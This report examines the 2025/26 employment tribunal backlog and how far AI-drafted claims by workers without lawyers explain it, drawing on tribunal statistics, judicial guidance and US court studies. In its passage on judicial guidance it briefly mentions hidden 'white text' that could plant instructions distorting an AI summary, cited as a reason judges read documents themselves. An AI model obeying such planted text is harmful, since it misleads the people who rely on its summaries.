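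Some lawyers see benefits for the tribunals too. In *ChatGPT says I can get aggravated damages*, Karen Jackson, whose law firm acts for employees, asked the chatbot about compensation, and it offered to help frame the claim step by step. She thought this could be "invaluable assistance for litigants in person" and that judges would be grateful for well-drafted claims. Penningtons Manches Cooper, writing from the employer's side, accepted that AI could reduce the imbalance between a worker without a lawyer and an employer with specialist lawyers. The tribunals' rules require judges to consider whether the parties are on an equal footing.

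### General chatbots, specialist services and what advice bodies say

Many workers use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, which can draft a complete claim from a short request. No one who knows British employment law checks the draft unless the worker finds someone to do it.

Specialist services such as Valla break the job into steps. Valla helps users put events on a timeline and store their emails and messages in one place. It can then generate grievance letters, the details of a claim and witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Employment law platform targets DIY market with £500 service*. Shell said Valla was for people who could not otherwise bring a claim and was not trying to replace lawyers.

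Legal Futures' *Employment law platform raises £2m to expand use of GenAI* reported that Valla had helped 12,000 people bring their own claims by the time it raised £2 million in June 2025. Valla charged £96 for a claim form and £90 for an hour with a "legal coach", who might be a solicitor or an HR professional. Shell said people could often run their own cases but struggled to identify in legal terms what had happened to them. Valla's AI reads their documents and suggests what the claim is really about, and a coach then checks the suggestion. In the care worker's case, a coach could have removed the unfair dismissal complaint before the employer saw it.

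Other services leave the checking to the user. *I'm Not Represented — I Just Used an App* (McIlveen, 2026), a guide for employers' solicitors, describes Grapple Law as an "entirely unregulated" service that generates claim forms and legal letters without a solicitor. Grapple Law is not a law firm, so its users are still litigants in person. Valla does not represent claimants either. The records may therefore not distinguish workers who have paid for help from those who have had none.

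Acas accepts that people will use chatbots. In *Using AI*, it says chatbots can help with summaries, first drafts and plain English explanations, but workers should not rely on them alone. Their training may not have covered UK employment law, so Acas recommends checking their output against its own advice or GOV.UK, or calling its helpline. In its account of 2025/26, Acas reported that it had also changed its online advice so that AI search tools can find and summarise it accurately.

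About one in six people with a legal problem of any kind turns to AI for advice, but only 6% of those who do use nothing else, according to research by the law reform charity JUSTICE, described in *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*. AI users were less likely than others to have had help from a solicitor or barrister, but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. JUSTICE thought this could explain reports that advice agencies are struggling with growing amounts of AI-generated paperwork. If so, chatbots may be giving advisers more to read, as they do judges, and leaving them less time for other people who need free advice.

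### The October 2025 guidance for judges

The judiciary updated its AI guidance on 31 October 2025, according to the copy in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*. The judiciary's own copy, which has the same wording on litigants in person, is dated 8 October. The guidance applies to every court and tribunal in England and Wales and to tribunals under the Senior President of Tribunals, so it is not specific to employment claims.

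*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) acknowledges that chatbots may be the only source of advice some litigants have. It adds that these litigants can rarely check legal information and may not know that chatbots make mistakes. If a litigant appears to have used a chatbot to write a document, the judge can ask whether they did and what they did to check its accuracy. The judge should also tell the litigant that they are responsible for what they submit. The April version gave the same instructions.

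Judges should look out for:

- unfamiliar cases or citations, sometimes from the United States
- parties relying on different sets of cases for the same legal point
- arguments that do not match the judge's understanding of the law
- American spelling or overseas cases
- writing that seems persuasive but contains obvious errors of substance
- leftover chatbot text, such as "as an AI language model, I can't"

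The care worker's draft might show several of these signs, but someone who copied bad law from a website in 2015 could have produced most of them too. A carefully checked AI draft might show none. The list can help a judge decide when to ask a question, but it would not be a reliable way to count AI-drafted claims.

The guidance allows litigants to use AI and does not require them to declare it. Lawyers who use it responsibly do not normally have to mention it either, though they have a professional duty to make sure that what they submit is accurate. Judges may use AI to summarise documents, plan presentations and deal with emails. The judiciary advised them not to use it for legal research they could not verify or for legal analysis, which it said the public chatbots of the time did not do convincingly.

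Judges must always read the underlying documents, whatever tools they use. One practical reason is "white text", which a party can hide in a document so that a computer reads it and a person does not, and which could carry an instruction that distorts an AI summary. The rule also means that judges must read a 14-page claim themselves, even if the worker used AI to write it. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, stressed judges' personal responsibility for everything produced in their name when he welcomed the guidance in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

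Judges should also treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. Workers face a similar risk. If the care worker pasted residents' records into one to prove that staffing was unsafe, she might breach data protection or confidentiality rules. Penningtons Manches Cooper suggests that an employer could use such a breach to argue for lower compensation in an unfair dismissal claim.

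The guidance doesn't limit the length of claims, and judges often ask about AI after the employer has paid for a response. In Scotland in autumn 2025, the first case management hearing in an open-track case was held about ten weeks after the claim arrived, usually well past the employer's 28-day deadline to respond.

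## April 2025 to March 2026: claims rose 39% while fewer cases were closed

Employment tribunals received 50,000 single claims in the year to March 2026, 39% more than the year before. They closed 26,000, which was 12% fewer. Open single claims grew by 55% that year to 64,000, the figure news outlets reported in August.

### How much of the growth came from extra claims

The Ministry of Justice's June 2026 bulletin gave the percentage changes but not the previous year's totals, which can be calculated. The 50,000 single claims received in 2025/26 were 39% more than the year before, which implies about 36,000 in 2024/25 (50,000 ÷ 1.39). The 26,000 closed were 12% fewer, which implies about 29,500 the year before (26,000 ÷ 0.88).

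| Single claims | 2024/25 (calculated) | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 36,000 | 50,000 | up 14,000 |
| Closed | 29,500 | 26,000 | down 3,500 |
| Received minus closed | 6,500 | 24,000 | up 17,500 |
| Open at the end of March | 41,000 | 64,000 | up 23,000 |

The tribunals were already receiving about 6,500 more claims a year than they closed. In 2025/26 that gap widened by 17,500, with 14,000 of the increase coming from extra claims and 3,500 from fewer closures. The backlog would still have grown by about 10,000 if claims had stayed at 36,000, and by about 20,500 if closures had stayed at 29,500.

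Rounding has little effect on this split. The ministry rounds large numbers to the nearest thousand and percentages to the nearest whole number, so the extra claims could number 13,800 to 14,300 and the lost closures 3,300 to 3,800. The earlier gap of 6,500 is less certain and could be about 5,200 to 7,600. Rounding could also explain why the 24,000 in the third row is more than the 23,000 in the fourth.

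The 39% rise is calculated from revised figures for 2024/25. In October 2025 Clarke, the president for England and Wales, told the national user group that tribunals had received 42,000 single claims in 2024/25 and closed 32,000, according to Employment Tribunals (England & Wales). Those were the published figures at the time. Comparing them with the 2025/26 figures, which include 50,000 claims received, gives a 19% rise in claims instead of 39%, and a 19% fall in closures instead of 12%. HMCTS had estimated that it had overcounted about 4,500 receipts in total since July 2022, yet the revised figures imply a cut of about 6,000 for 2024/25 alone. The 39% compares like with like, but its accuracy depends on the corrections, and the ministry was still reviewing the quality of the data in September 2026.

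Acas's records also show a large increase, and a fault in the tribunals' database could not have caused it, because Acas keeps its records separately. Acas had received 71,000 requests for early conciliation by the end of September 2025, 26% more than a year earlier. By March 2026 the number for the year had passed 135,000, with more than 3,600 arriving in one week in February, according to *Employment Tribunals Under Strain* (2026), a summary of the March user group meeting by the law firm Herrington Carmichael.

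Claims also arrived faster as the year went on. Irwin Mitchell's *Justice delayed is justice denied* (2025) gave the number of claims received from July to September, and DAC Beachcroft gave the open caseload at the end of that quarter. The October to December figures come from *Employment tribunals still under pressure according to latest figures* by Peninsula, a firm that advises employers. The first row is calculated from percentage changes that the Ministry of Justice published a year later.

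| Quarter | Single claims received | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | about 11,000 | about 46,000 |
| July to September 2025 | 12,000 | 52,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,000 | 58,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,000 | 64,000 |

The 15,000 claims in the last quarter were 50% more than in January to March 2025, so by the spring claims were growing faster than the annual rate of 39%.

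Some reports greatly overstated the number of new claims in January to March 2026. HR Grapevine's *Employment tribunal backlog tops 530,000 as unfair dismissal & disability claims surge* (2026) and Peninsula both put it at 52,400, which is the whole year's 50,000 single claims plus its 2,400 new lead cases. Tribunals received 22,000 claims in the quarter, including 7,200 multiple claims counted individually.

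The ministry's summary could mislead in the opposite direction, because its heading for the year describes a decrease in employment tribunal receipts. Receipts decreased because multiple claims fell by 40%, to 44,000, which outweighed the rise in single claims. Since a group of multiple claims can share one hearing, this reduced judges' workload by much less than it reduced the number of claims.

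The increase of 14,000 claims is neither an estimate of AI's effect nor an upper limit on it. Some of those claims would have arrived without chatbots, and chatbots presumably also helped with some of the 36,000 claims that tribunals were already getting each year. AI could also have contributed to the fall in closures, if longer documents took up judges' time.

Many claims settle or are withdrawn within months, so a jump in new claims should normally bring some extra closures in the same year. Closures fell by 3,500 instead, which is more worrying than the size of the drop suggests.

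### Judges sat about as often but closed fewer cases

Critics of the government have focused on funding for sitting days, the days on which judges hear cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘National disgrace’* reported that tribunals would be funded for 34,590 days "this year" (2026/27), about 1,000 fewer than two years before. That allocation cannot explain why closures fell in 2025/26, the year before it applied.

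Lammy (2026), the justice secretary, had first announced an even lower allocation of 32,590 days for employment tribunals in 2026/27, while removing the limit on Crown court sittings. The Bureau found that late funding from the business department then reduced the cut by about two-thirds, which is consistent with an extra 2,000 days. Lammy expected to fund 34,010 days in 2027/28 and 35,970 in 2028/29. Under those plans, the allocation would not return to roughly its 2024/25 level until 2028/29.

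The government funded 33,900 sitting days for 2025/26, which Leong (2025), in *Employment Tribunals Service*, described to the House of Lords as "maximum judicial capacity". This was about 1,700 fewer than the 2024/25 allocation, but slightly more than the 33,787 days that judges actually sat that year (Spencer West, *Employment tribunals feel weight of claims as hearing dates stretch to 2030*, 2026). Tribunals usually sit for fewer days than they are allocated.

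| Year | Days funded | Days sat | Single claims closed | Closed per 100 days sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | about 35,600 | 33,787 | about 29,500 | 87 |
| 2025/26 | 33,900 | about 33,600 | 26,000 | 77 |
| 2026/27 | 34,590 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

The Ministry of Justice says that employment cases took up 20% of tribunal judges' sittings in 2025/26, and that mental health cases took up 28%, or 47,000 sittings. Employment cases therefore took up an estimated 33,600 sittings, though the number could be anywhere from 32,000 to 35,000 because the ministry's figures are rounded.

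The last column divides closed cases by sitting days, a method the justice minister Sackman (2025) suggested to MPs in *Employment Tribunals Service*. The measure is crude because many cases close without a hearing. Still, judges seem to have sat for nearly as many days as the year before while closing about 11% fewer single claims per day. Even at the bottom of the range, a loss of sitting days would account for only about half the fall in closures.

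The ministry's sitting-day figures exclude the days that employment judges spend in chambers, dealing with paperwork and applications outside a hearing. If documents got longer and applications more frequent, as Clarke said in October 2025, the figures would not include some of the extra work.

### Complex cases take up more days

The most likely reason for fewer closures per day is that cases have become harder to finish. Clarke said that open-track claims made up 60% of new claims nationally in October 2025 and close to 70% in London. By the March 2026 meeting, the national share was 61%.

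Omar Khalil, the regional judge for London South, which is based in Croydon, said that each month the region could fit in only four hearings of more than ten days, along with 12 of six to nine days and 15 of five days. Those 31 cases need at least 190 days of a judge's time, which would be enough for 190 one-day hearings about unpaid wages or holiday pay.

Disability had become by far the most common type of discrimination claim, and Herrington Carmichael reported that it accounted for almost half of all discrimination claims by March 2026. Clarke said that claimants in these cases often need adjustments, which also make hearings longer.

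Accounts differ on how much the mix has changed. Herrington Carmichael's summary of the March meeting said that 15 to 20 years ago complex claims made up 20% to 25% of the total. Another law firm's summary of the same meeting, didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026), put the old share at about 15%. It also described the whole 61% as discrimination claims, although the open track includes whistleblowing too. Neither old share matches Clarke's earlier figure of about 30%, though his was for a more recent period. All three accounts have the share rising, but they differ too much to reliably support a claim that it has quadrupled.

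The share is also lower at the earlier conciliation stage, where open-track cases made up 41% of individual cases brought by workers in January to March 2026, according to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*. That was the same as in the previous quarter. Simple disputes over pay may be more likely to end at conciliation, leaving the tribunals with a harder mix of cases.

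But the open-track share had risen by only a few percentage points a year since 2023, and such a gradual change cannot easily explain so sharp a fall in one year. Either hearings also got longer, as the Scottish president described, or something else was slowing the tribunals down.

Administration is one possible reason that fewer cases were closed. Each member of staff was handling nearly twice as many cases as in 2022, according to research by the charity Work Rights Centre, reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Lawyers told the charity that they waited months for answers to applications. One spent two years trying to get a judgment corrected and then gave up.

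Late cancellations also waste time. In October 2025 London East was booking three cases for each judge, assuming that some would settle or drop out. When too few did, the tribunal had to postpone cases because no judge was available, usually for another three to six months. Those cases stay open, and the parties may have to prepare again.

Long waits may also delay settlements. An employer with a hearing date three years away is under little pressure to make an offer now. Cases that settle later stay in the open caseload for longer, even though no judge has to hear them.

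Judges were trying to settle more cases through mediation, and 40 more of them had trained as mediators by October 2025. Judge Benjimin Burgher, who leads this work, said that 72% of judicial mediations succeeded and that they had saved more than 3,000 hearing days, which is about 9% of a year's sittings.

### The tribunals could not fill their vacancies

The tribunals began recruiting for 36 full-time equivalent salaried judges in March 2025. A year later Clarke told the user group that the tribunals had filled 25.5 of those posts. The shortfall of 10.5 was entirely in London, according to didlaw. London South needed 11 full-time equivalent judges and got fewer than half.

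Clarke blamed London's cost of living and said candidates were less willing to relocate than before. Some new judges agreed to split their time between London and another region. The tribunals opened another competition, for 55 full-time equivalent posts, on the day of the March meeting.

The recruitment results came too late to affect closures in 2025/26, but the vacancies they were meant to fill existed early enough to do so. The salaried bench in England and Wales was equivalent to about 140 full-time judges in April 2024, according to the Employment Tribunals National User Group's *15 April 2024 NUG Minutes ET* (2024), so 36 vacancies equalled about a quarter of it. Salaried judges also sit most of the days in employment cases, although the tribunals have many more fee-paid judges, who sit part-time.

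Meanwhile, experienced judges kept leaving. In October 2025 Clarke reported that six salaried judges had recently retired, two had moved to the circuit bench and one had died in service. Four of the retired judges were going to carry on part-time.

Sources differ on whether the number of judges has risen or fallen. The Work Rights Centre found that it had dropped by nearly a fifth since 2022, to 308 in England and Wales. The government minister Katz (2025), in *Letter from Lord Katz to Lord Hunt of Wirral 2 September 2025*, wrote that there were 21 more salaried judges in 2024 than in 2023, and that 50 fee-paid judges had joined in 2024. The user group's minutes for April 2024 list 165 salaried and 350 fee-paid judges, far more than 308, so the Work Rights Centre was probably using a different definition. Sitting days are a better guide to capacity than these headcounts.

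Katz also pointed to the "Virtual Region", which matches available judges with video hearings elsewhere in the country. It had provided more than 1,800 extra sitting days in the previous financial year, about 5% of the total. This helps a region such as London South borrow judges from places with shorter queues, but it does not increase the total number of judges.

The Work Rights Centre argued that long-term underinvestment, rather than an unusually high number of claims, was driving the crisis. Solicitor News' *Employment Tribunal backlog soars past 65,000 cases in justice crisis* reported the charity's finding that the backlog grew more than three times as fast as sitting days in the two years to March 2025. The charity's argument is strong for that period, when tribunals could not keep up even with 36,000 single claims a year, well below the rate of early 2013. It fits 2025/26 less well,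 because extra claims then added four times as much to the gap between new and closed claims as fewer closures did. More judges would have helped in both periods, but to keep the backlog level in 2025/26 the tribunals would have had to close nearly twice as many single claims as they did.

### What the claims were about

Just over half of the complaints that tribunals received from January to March 2026 were of three types, according to the Ministry of Justice.

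| Complaint | Share of complaints received | Change in share over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair dismissal | 23% | up 1 percentage point |
| Disability discrimination | 16% | up 3 points |
| Unpaid wages (officially "unauthorised deductions") | 13% | up 1 point |

These are shares of complaints, and one claim can include several. The care worker's form could add one complaint to the first row and another to the second. This is also why disability discrimination can be 16% of complaints while open-track cases are 61% of claims.

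Simpler claims also appear to be leaving the system first. Claims that tribunals closed that quarter averaged 2.0 complaints each, compared with about 2.2 for new claims and nearly 2.4 for claims still open at the end of March.

All these figures cover only single claims on the Reform platform, which held 12,000 of the quarter's 15,000 new single claims. They can overstate growth, because the number of complaints recorded there rises as more cases move onto the platform, even if workers complain no more often. If a tribunal office received 100 whistleblowing complaints every quarter, with half of them on Reform last year and all of them this year, the data would show whistleblowing complaints doubling at that office.

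The ministry therefore calls comparisons of volume with the previous year "meaningless" until the numbers settle, and publishes only changes in share. HR Grapevine nevertheless reported "sharp increases" in unfair dismissal, disability discrimination and whistleblowing claims. Linklaters, a large law firm, cited significant growth in discrimination and whistleblowing claims as a sign that workers were bringing more sophisticated cases. The growth may well be real, since Clarke and Acas both described an increase in open-track cases, but any growth rate taken from the Reform tables will mix new complaints with the effects of the move.

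Single claims rose by 50% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and disability discrimination went from 13% to 16% of complaints. If claims on Reform were typical of all claims in both years, and the average number of complaints per claim stayed the same, disability complaints rose by about 85%. The same calculation for unfair dismissal gives about 57%. Those assumptions could easily be wrong, so these rough estimates are useful mainly as a check on much larger figures.

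### Hearing dates in 2029 and 2030

At the rate of closures in 2025/26, tribunals would have needed about two and a half years to clear the 64,000 single claims open in March 2026, even if no new claims had arrived. A year earlier, the same calculation gave about 17 months.

HMCTS had no formal data on waiting times by region, so Clarke collected dates from the regional judges. London South had the longest waits, and they grew quickly over the winter. The dates below are for hearings that tribunals were booking at the time. They come from the October 2025 minutes and the two law firms' summaries of the March 2026 meeting.

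| Length of hearing | Most regions, October 2025 | London South, October 2025 | London South, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 days | by mid-2026 | first half of 2027 | early 2028 |
| 3 to 5 days | 2026 | second half of 2027 | 2029 (five days) |
| More than 10 days | varied | early 2029 | no figure |

In five months, the likely date for a five-day hearing in London South became at least a year later. Dates for two-day hearings elsewhere were also getting later, and by March tribunals were often booking these hearings for 2027.

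Waits varied widely, even within regions. In the South East in October 2025, Reading and Watford were booking many hearings for 2028, while Bury St Edmunds and Norwich could offer earlier dates. Midlands East had lost judges to retirement and transfers, and was booking into late 2027 or early 2028. Scotland, Wales and northern England had shorter delays.

Some cases will take longer than the regional dates suggest. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism heard of a fairly simple three-day case in London South, filed at the end of 2025, with a hearing set for January 2030. Harrison, in *The low down*, described a claim that Catriona Ball brought on behalf of her husband Lewis after he died in 2024, weeks after leaving a job he believed had made him ill. His former employer contests the claim, and a judge will not hear it until 2029.

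Tribunals book hearings by length, so a worker who adds complaints can also lengthen her own wait. If the care worker's 14-page draft turned a five-day hearing in London South into a six-day one, she would compete for one of 12 monthly places instead of one of 15. Beatrice Young, a solicitor at didlaw, advised people who bring their own claims, with or without AI, that "the simpler your claim, the sooner it will be heard".

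## Spring 2026: how much of the rise can be put down to AI?

AI chatbots could add to the backlog by leading more workers to claim, making claims longer and more complex, or slowing the closing of cases. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, the same number of workers could send in much longer documents, or many more workers could send in short claims that a judge can hear in a morning.

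### What judges said in March

The national user group met on 12 March 2026, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has published the minutes online. They record a "shared view" among judges that AI was "likely behind an increase in the complexity of claims", according to Irish Legal News' *Britain*. The judges also linked AI to inflated schedules of loss and to applications for reconsideration and interim relief, as Clarke had in October 2025.

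The number of claims is not on that list. Clarke told the meeting that the rise in receipts had no obvious explanation and called the judges' view about complexity anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). Scottish Legal News later ran a headline blaming AI for the 39% rise in claims, but the remarks it quoted from the minutes were about complexity and particular kinds of application. The judges could not have been explaining the 39% figure, because the Ministry of Justice published it three months after they met.

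Walker reported a high volume of correspondence, mostly from people without lawyers and often written with AI. The number of claims doesn't measure the work this correspondence creates. A worker who dislikes a judge's order can get a chatbot to draft a three-page objection in a minute, and someone in the tribunal office then has to read it and decide whether a judge needs to see it.

Judges read claims every week, so they can reliably describe their length and style, but they are less well placed to know why more people are claiming. A judge who recognises a chatbot's prose cannot tell whether, without the chatbot, the worker would have written a shorter form, paid a solicitor or given up.

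### The Work Rights Centre and Cambridge explanations

In a May 2026 report, the Work Rights Centre blamed the backlog mainly on a lack of judges, sitting days and staff. The charity used official statistics, freedom of information requests, interviews with practitioners and the user group's minutes, according to Labour Hub. It argued in part that tribunals used to cope with many more claims than they receive now. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026), a summary for employers, even said there was "little evidence to suggest that workers are bringing more claims".

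Official figures show that tribunals received 13,000 single claims in October to December 2025 and closed 5,700. Morton Fraser MacRoberts' *Employment Law* (2026) reported these figures in April under the heading of a "substantial increase".

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported, more cautiously, that claims were still below their levels in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. At the end of 2025, single claims were only just below their pandemic peak of 13,200 a quarter, and in the next quarter they rose above it to 15,000. Total claims may still be below their pandemic level if each claim in a multiple case is counted separately, but multiple claims are a poor guide to judges' workload.

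The charity's regional figures are stronger evidence. Judges in London had more than twice the caseload of judges elsewhere in England, and five times that of judges in Wales. Workers in Wales can use the same chatbots as workers in London, so AI is unlikely to explain much of such a wide gap. Staffing probably explains much of it, although London also gets a larger share of complex claims. These differences help explain why waits are worst in London, but not why the number of claims rose nationally.

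The Work Rights Centre named chatbots and the loss of legal aid as reasons for the growth in complex cases, and one solicitor told its researchers that AI "creates reams and reams of things to read".

Barnard and Fraser Butlin, the Cambridge researchers, put more weight on the kind of claim workers bring, calling the rising volume of discrimination and whistleblowing cases a significant driver of the backlog. They said AI had made the backlog worse because litigants in person often flood tribunals with irrelevant documents (University of Cambridge Faculty of Law). Barnard told Harrison that ChatGPT and similar tools were a "massive problem" because they inflated and complicated claims.

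Their proposals are based on a large empirical study, which they set out in a 379-page book, according to Withers' *As the employment tribunal system struggles employment lawyers propose solutions*. But the university's announcement gave no figures for how many claims involve AI or how much paperwork AI adds to them.

The mix of claims has changed, which weakens the Work Rights Centre's comparison with the past. The two law firms' summaries of the March meeting suggest that, 15 to 20 years ago, at most roughly a quarter of hearings were open track. If an open-track hearing takes five days and any other hearing takes one, 100 hearings need 200 days when a quarter are open track and 344 days when 61% are. Even with the same number of judges, a tribunal that coped with 50,000 claims then could easily fail to cope with 50,000 now.

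The Cambridge explanation fits the long decline better than it fits the sudden jump in 2025/26, because the mix of claims had been changing too slowly to account for that jump.

### Whether AI brings more claims

If cheap drafting were the main reason for the rise in claims, open-track claims should have grown much faster than the rest.

The tribunals have not published the open-track share for 2024/25. Clarke put it at just over half in April 2023 and at 60% in October 2025, so 57% is a reasonable guess. The table combines that guess with the 61% he gave in March 2026. His shares are for England and Wales, while the totals include Scotland.

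| Single claims | 2024/25 (estimated) | 2025/26 (estimated) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | 20,500 | 30,500 | 49% |
| All other claims | 15,500 | 19,500 | 26% |
| Total | 36,000 | 50,000 | 39% |

In these figures, complex claims grew about twice as fast as simpler ones, as one would expect if chatbots were having an effect. But simpler claims also grew by a quarter in one year, and easier drafting does not explain that well. Claims for unpaid wages, where a chatbot saves the least work, rose slightly as a share of complaints in early 2026.

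If whatever raised the number of simpler claims also raised complex ones by 26%, that leaves about 4,700 of the 14,000 extra claims for causes that affect mainly complex cases, such as AI drafting or greater awareness of disability rights. This result depends heavily on the guess that the earlier open-track share was 57%. With a share of 60%, the remainder would be only about 1,300, and with 54% it would be about 7,600.

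AI's effect could exceed this, because a chatbot can also prompt a claim without drafting it. A worker might ask one whether her employer can withhold her last month's pay, learn that it can't, and fill in the form herself in four lines, in which a judge would see no sign of AI.

The same overlap makes it hard to treat awareness of rights as a rival explanation. Herrington Carmichael suggested that media coverage of mental health had helped more people recognise and describe possible discrimination, and that publicity about employment rights had made claims more likely. It also named AI tools as one way workers learn their rights.

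Acas told the March meeting that its caseload was growing mainly because of complex claims. But the most common types of dispute in its figures for the year were unfair dismissal (37,000 notifications) and wages (28,000), followed by disability discrimination (24,000).

A worse job market would also produce more claims, especially about dismissal and final pay. Past experience suggests this effect is fairly modest. The improving economy reduced claims by an estimated 8% in the fee years, and claims rose 18% in the first lockdown. Job losses could explain part of a 39% rise, but they would need to have an unusually large effect to explain most of it.

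Workers also have few places to get free advice. Only around three of London's 28 Citizens Advice offices have a specialist employment adviser, according to the note of the Justice Committee's *Access to Justice engagement event, Monday 9 March 2026* (2026). An adviser can encourage someone with a good case and tell someone with a bad one to drop or narrow it. Most employment law has been outside legal aid since 2013, so the shortage cannot by itself explain a jump in 2025, but it may well explain why so many workers turned to chatbots once they could.

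### Filings without lawyers in American courts

The best measurements come from the United States, where the federal courts record whether each side has a lawyer and researchers can obtain many of the complaints (the claim documents). Several studies have examined what happened after ChatGPT's release, but they draw on overlapping court records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had collected its own data.

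In these courts' 89 main districts, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share rose to 16.8% in 2025. It had barely changed during the recession that began in 2008, which makes an economic explanation for the later rise less likely.

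The timing also fits a technology that people took up gradually. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* found no effect in the first year and a growing effect in the next two. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards.

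The increase varied by type of case. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases, barely changed in labor cases, and fell in immigration and Social Security cases. American courts class job discrimination suits as civil rights cases and most wage suits as labor cases, so the pattern is consistent with chatbots helping most with long factual stories. In Britain, simpler claims rose too, which suggests that something besides AI drafting was increasing them.

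Cohen-Sasson also found that American filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 55%, from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, but that all civil filings rose by only 3%. Filings by people with lawyers fell slightly, but some of that decline had begun before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson saw no clear evidence that chatbots were replacing lawyers. In British tribunals, all single claims rose by 39% in one year, and the American totals show no comparable increase.

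Both studies also looked for AI-generated text in the complaints. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on a random sample of 1,600. It flagged only one of the 800 written before chatbots were available, so false alarms were rare. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

Cohen-Sasson scored complaints on three features of their writing and set the threshold using documents from before ChatGPT. The study covered civil rights cases and a group of cases under other federal statutes, the two categories where the overall signal was strongest. Among complaints written without a court's standard form, 13.9% showed signs of AI beyond what the earlier documents would predict.

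The 13.9% share in which detectors found AI use is much less than the growth in filings. If self-represented plaintiffs had kept filing at their earlier rate, about 35% of their later cases would not have been filed. Either the detectors miss a lot of AI use, or many people took a chatbot's advice and wrote the complaint themselves, or something else also encouraged them to sue. The comparison is rough because the 13.9% comes from only part of the courts' work.

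Shah and Levy argue that the break with the past is hard to explain if AI played no part, and the long stability before 2022 makes that argument convincing. They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there are no courts without them to use as a comparison.

The American figures can give a rough sense of scale for Britain. In 2022/23, the last year with a published figure, 31% of claimants had no recorded representative. If that share still applied in 2024/25, these claimants brought about 11,000 of the 36,000 single claims. Self-represented cases in the American courts grew by 62% between 2019 and 2025. The same growth in Britain would have added about 7,000 claims, half of the actual increase of 14,000, though the American growth took six years. To account for the whole increase, claims from people without representatives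 would have had to more than double in one year.

That could be too cautious. Filing a case in an American federal court costs $405, and judges there expect more detail at the outset, while a British worker can claim for free on a simple form. Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger in America's state courts, which are cheaper and less demanding. The share of British claimants without representatives may also have risen since 2022/23.

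AI has probably brought the tribunals some extra claims, but it could have caused most of the 2025/26 rise only if its effect was much stronger and faster than in American federal courts. CMS reported that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, warned that AI "may vastly increase" the number of civil, family and tribunal claims. This was a reasonable forecast, since many more people could still start using chatbots to draft claims.

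### Whether AI makes claims longer and more complex

The case for this is stronger, because judges, employers' lawyers and solicitors who help workers all describe it. Jessica Bass, a partner at the law firm Oury Clark, said that AI encourages a "kitchen sink" approach in which workers include every possible claim, however weak. According to Irish Legal News, The Economist described an NHS employee who used the chatbot Grok to prepare a 282-page workplace grievance containing 67 complaints. The grievance was internal, but if it led to a tribunal claim, both sides would probably have to deal with the document again.

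A chatbot can also change how the tribunal classifies a claim. Suppose a worker with a history of anxiety wants two weeks' unpaid wages, a claim that belongs on the short track. If she follows a chatbot's suggestion to add a complaint that her employer failed to make reasonable adjustments, the claim moves to the open track and joins the 61%. Whether or not the addition is justified, official figures would show one more complex case, although the events at work were the same.

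There is little sign so far that this happens often enough to change the total. The open-track share rose by only one percentage point between October 2025 and March 2026, while judges were becoming more confident that AI was a cause of complexity. Much of the extra difficulty may therefore come from longer narratives and more allegations in claims that would have been on the open track anyway.

American courts log every motion, response and order in a case as a docket entry. Shah and Levy counted the entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days. By spring 2025, the total for each court was 158% above its pre-chatbot average.

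Some of that increase comes from a rise in the number of cases. People without lawyers filed an average of about 23,000 cases a year from 2005 to 2022, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. In 2025 they filed about 41,000, roughly 80% more. That leaves an increase of roughly 40% in activity per case. This estimate is loose because the counts cover different sets of courts, but it is consistent with what Walker said about correspondence.

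The complaints that Cohen-Sasson's method flagged as AI-written cited many more legal authorities than the others. They also came disproportionately from people who had not previously appeared as plaintiffs in the sample, so a few habitual litigants using a new tool do not explain the pattern. First-time litigants are also the least likely to know which citations to remove.

Ireland has seen a similar change. Its Labour Court, which hears appeals in workplace disputes, noted in its annual report that cases were becoming more legally complex and needed more sitting days. Irish workers have access to the same chatbots, so AI could be a shared cause. But the open-track share in Britain was rising long before ChatGPT, and Irish cases may also have been growing more complex before then.

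The main weakness in the British evidence is that nobody has published a count of pages, words or allegations per claim over time. Lawyers are also more likely to remember the 282-page grievance than the 20 ordinary ones. Even allowing for that, accounts from people on both sides are consistent, and there is an obvious reason for AI to have this effect. AI is very likely making many claims longer, but it is much harder to say how much the average claim has grown.

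### Whether AI slows the closing of cases

Clarke and Walker explained that complex cases add to the backlog because they take longer to prepare, which lengthens waiting times, and longer to hear, which lowers "the rate at which the system can dispose of them". If AI makes claims more complex, it should therefore slow the tribunals down.

The timing limits how much of this can have happened in 2025/26. Claims take more than a year to close on average, so many of those that tribunals closed that year began in 2024 or early 2025, before AI drafting had come up at the user groups. The long claims that worried judges in March 2026 had mostly not reached a final hearing. If the judges are right, a good part of the slowdown from those claims is still to come.

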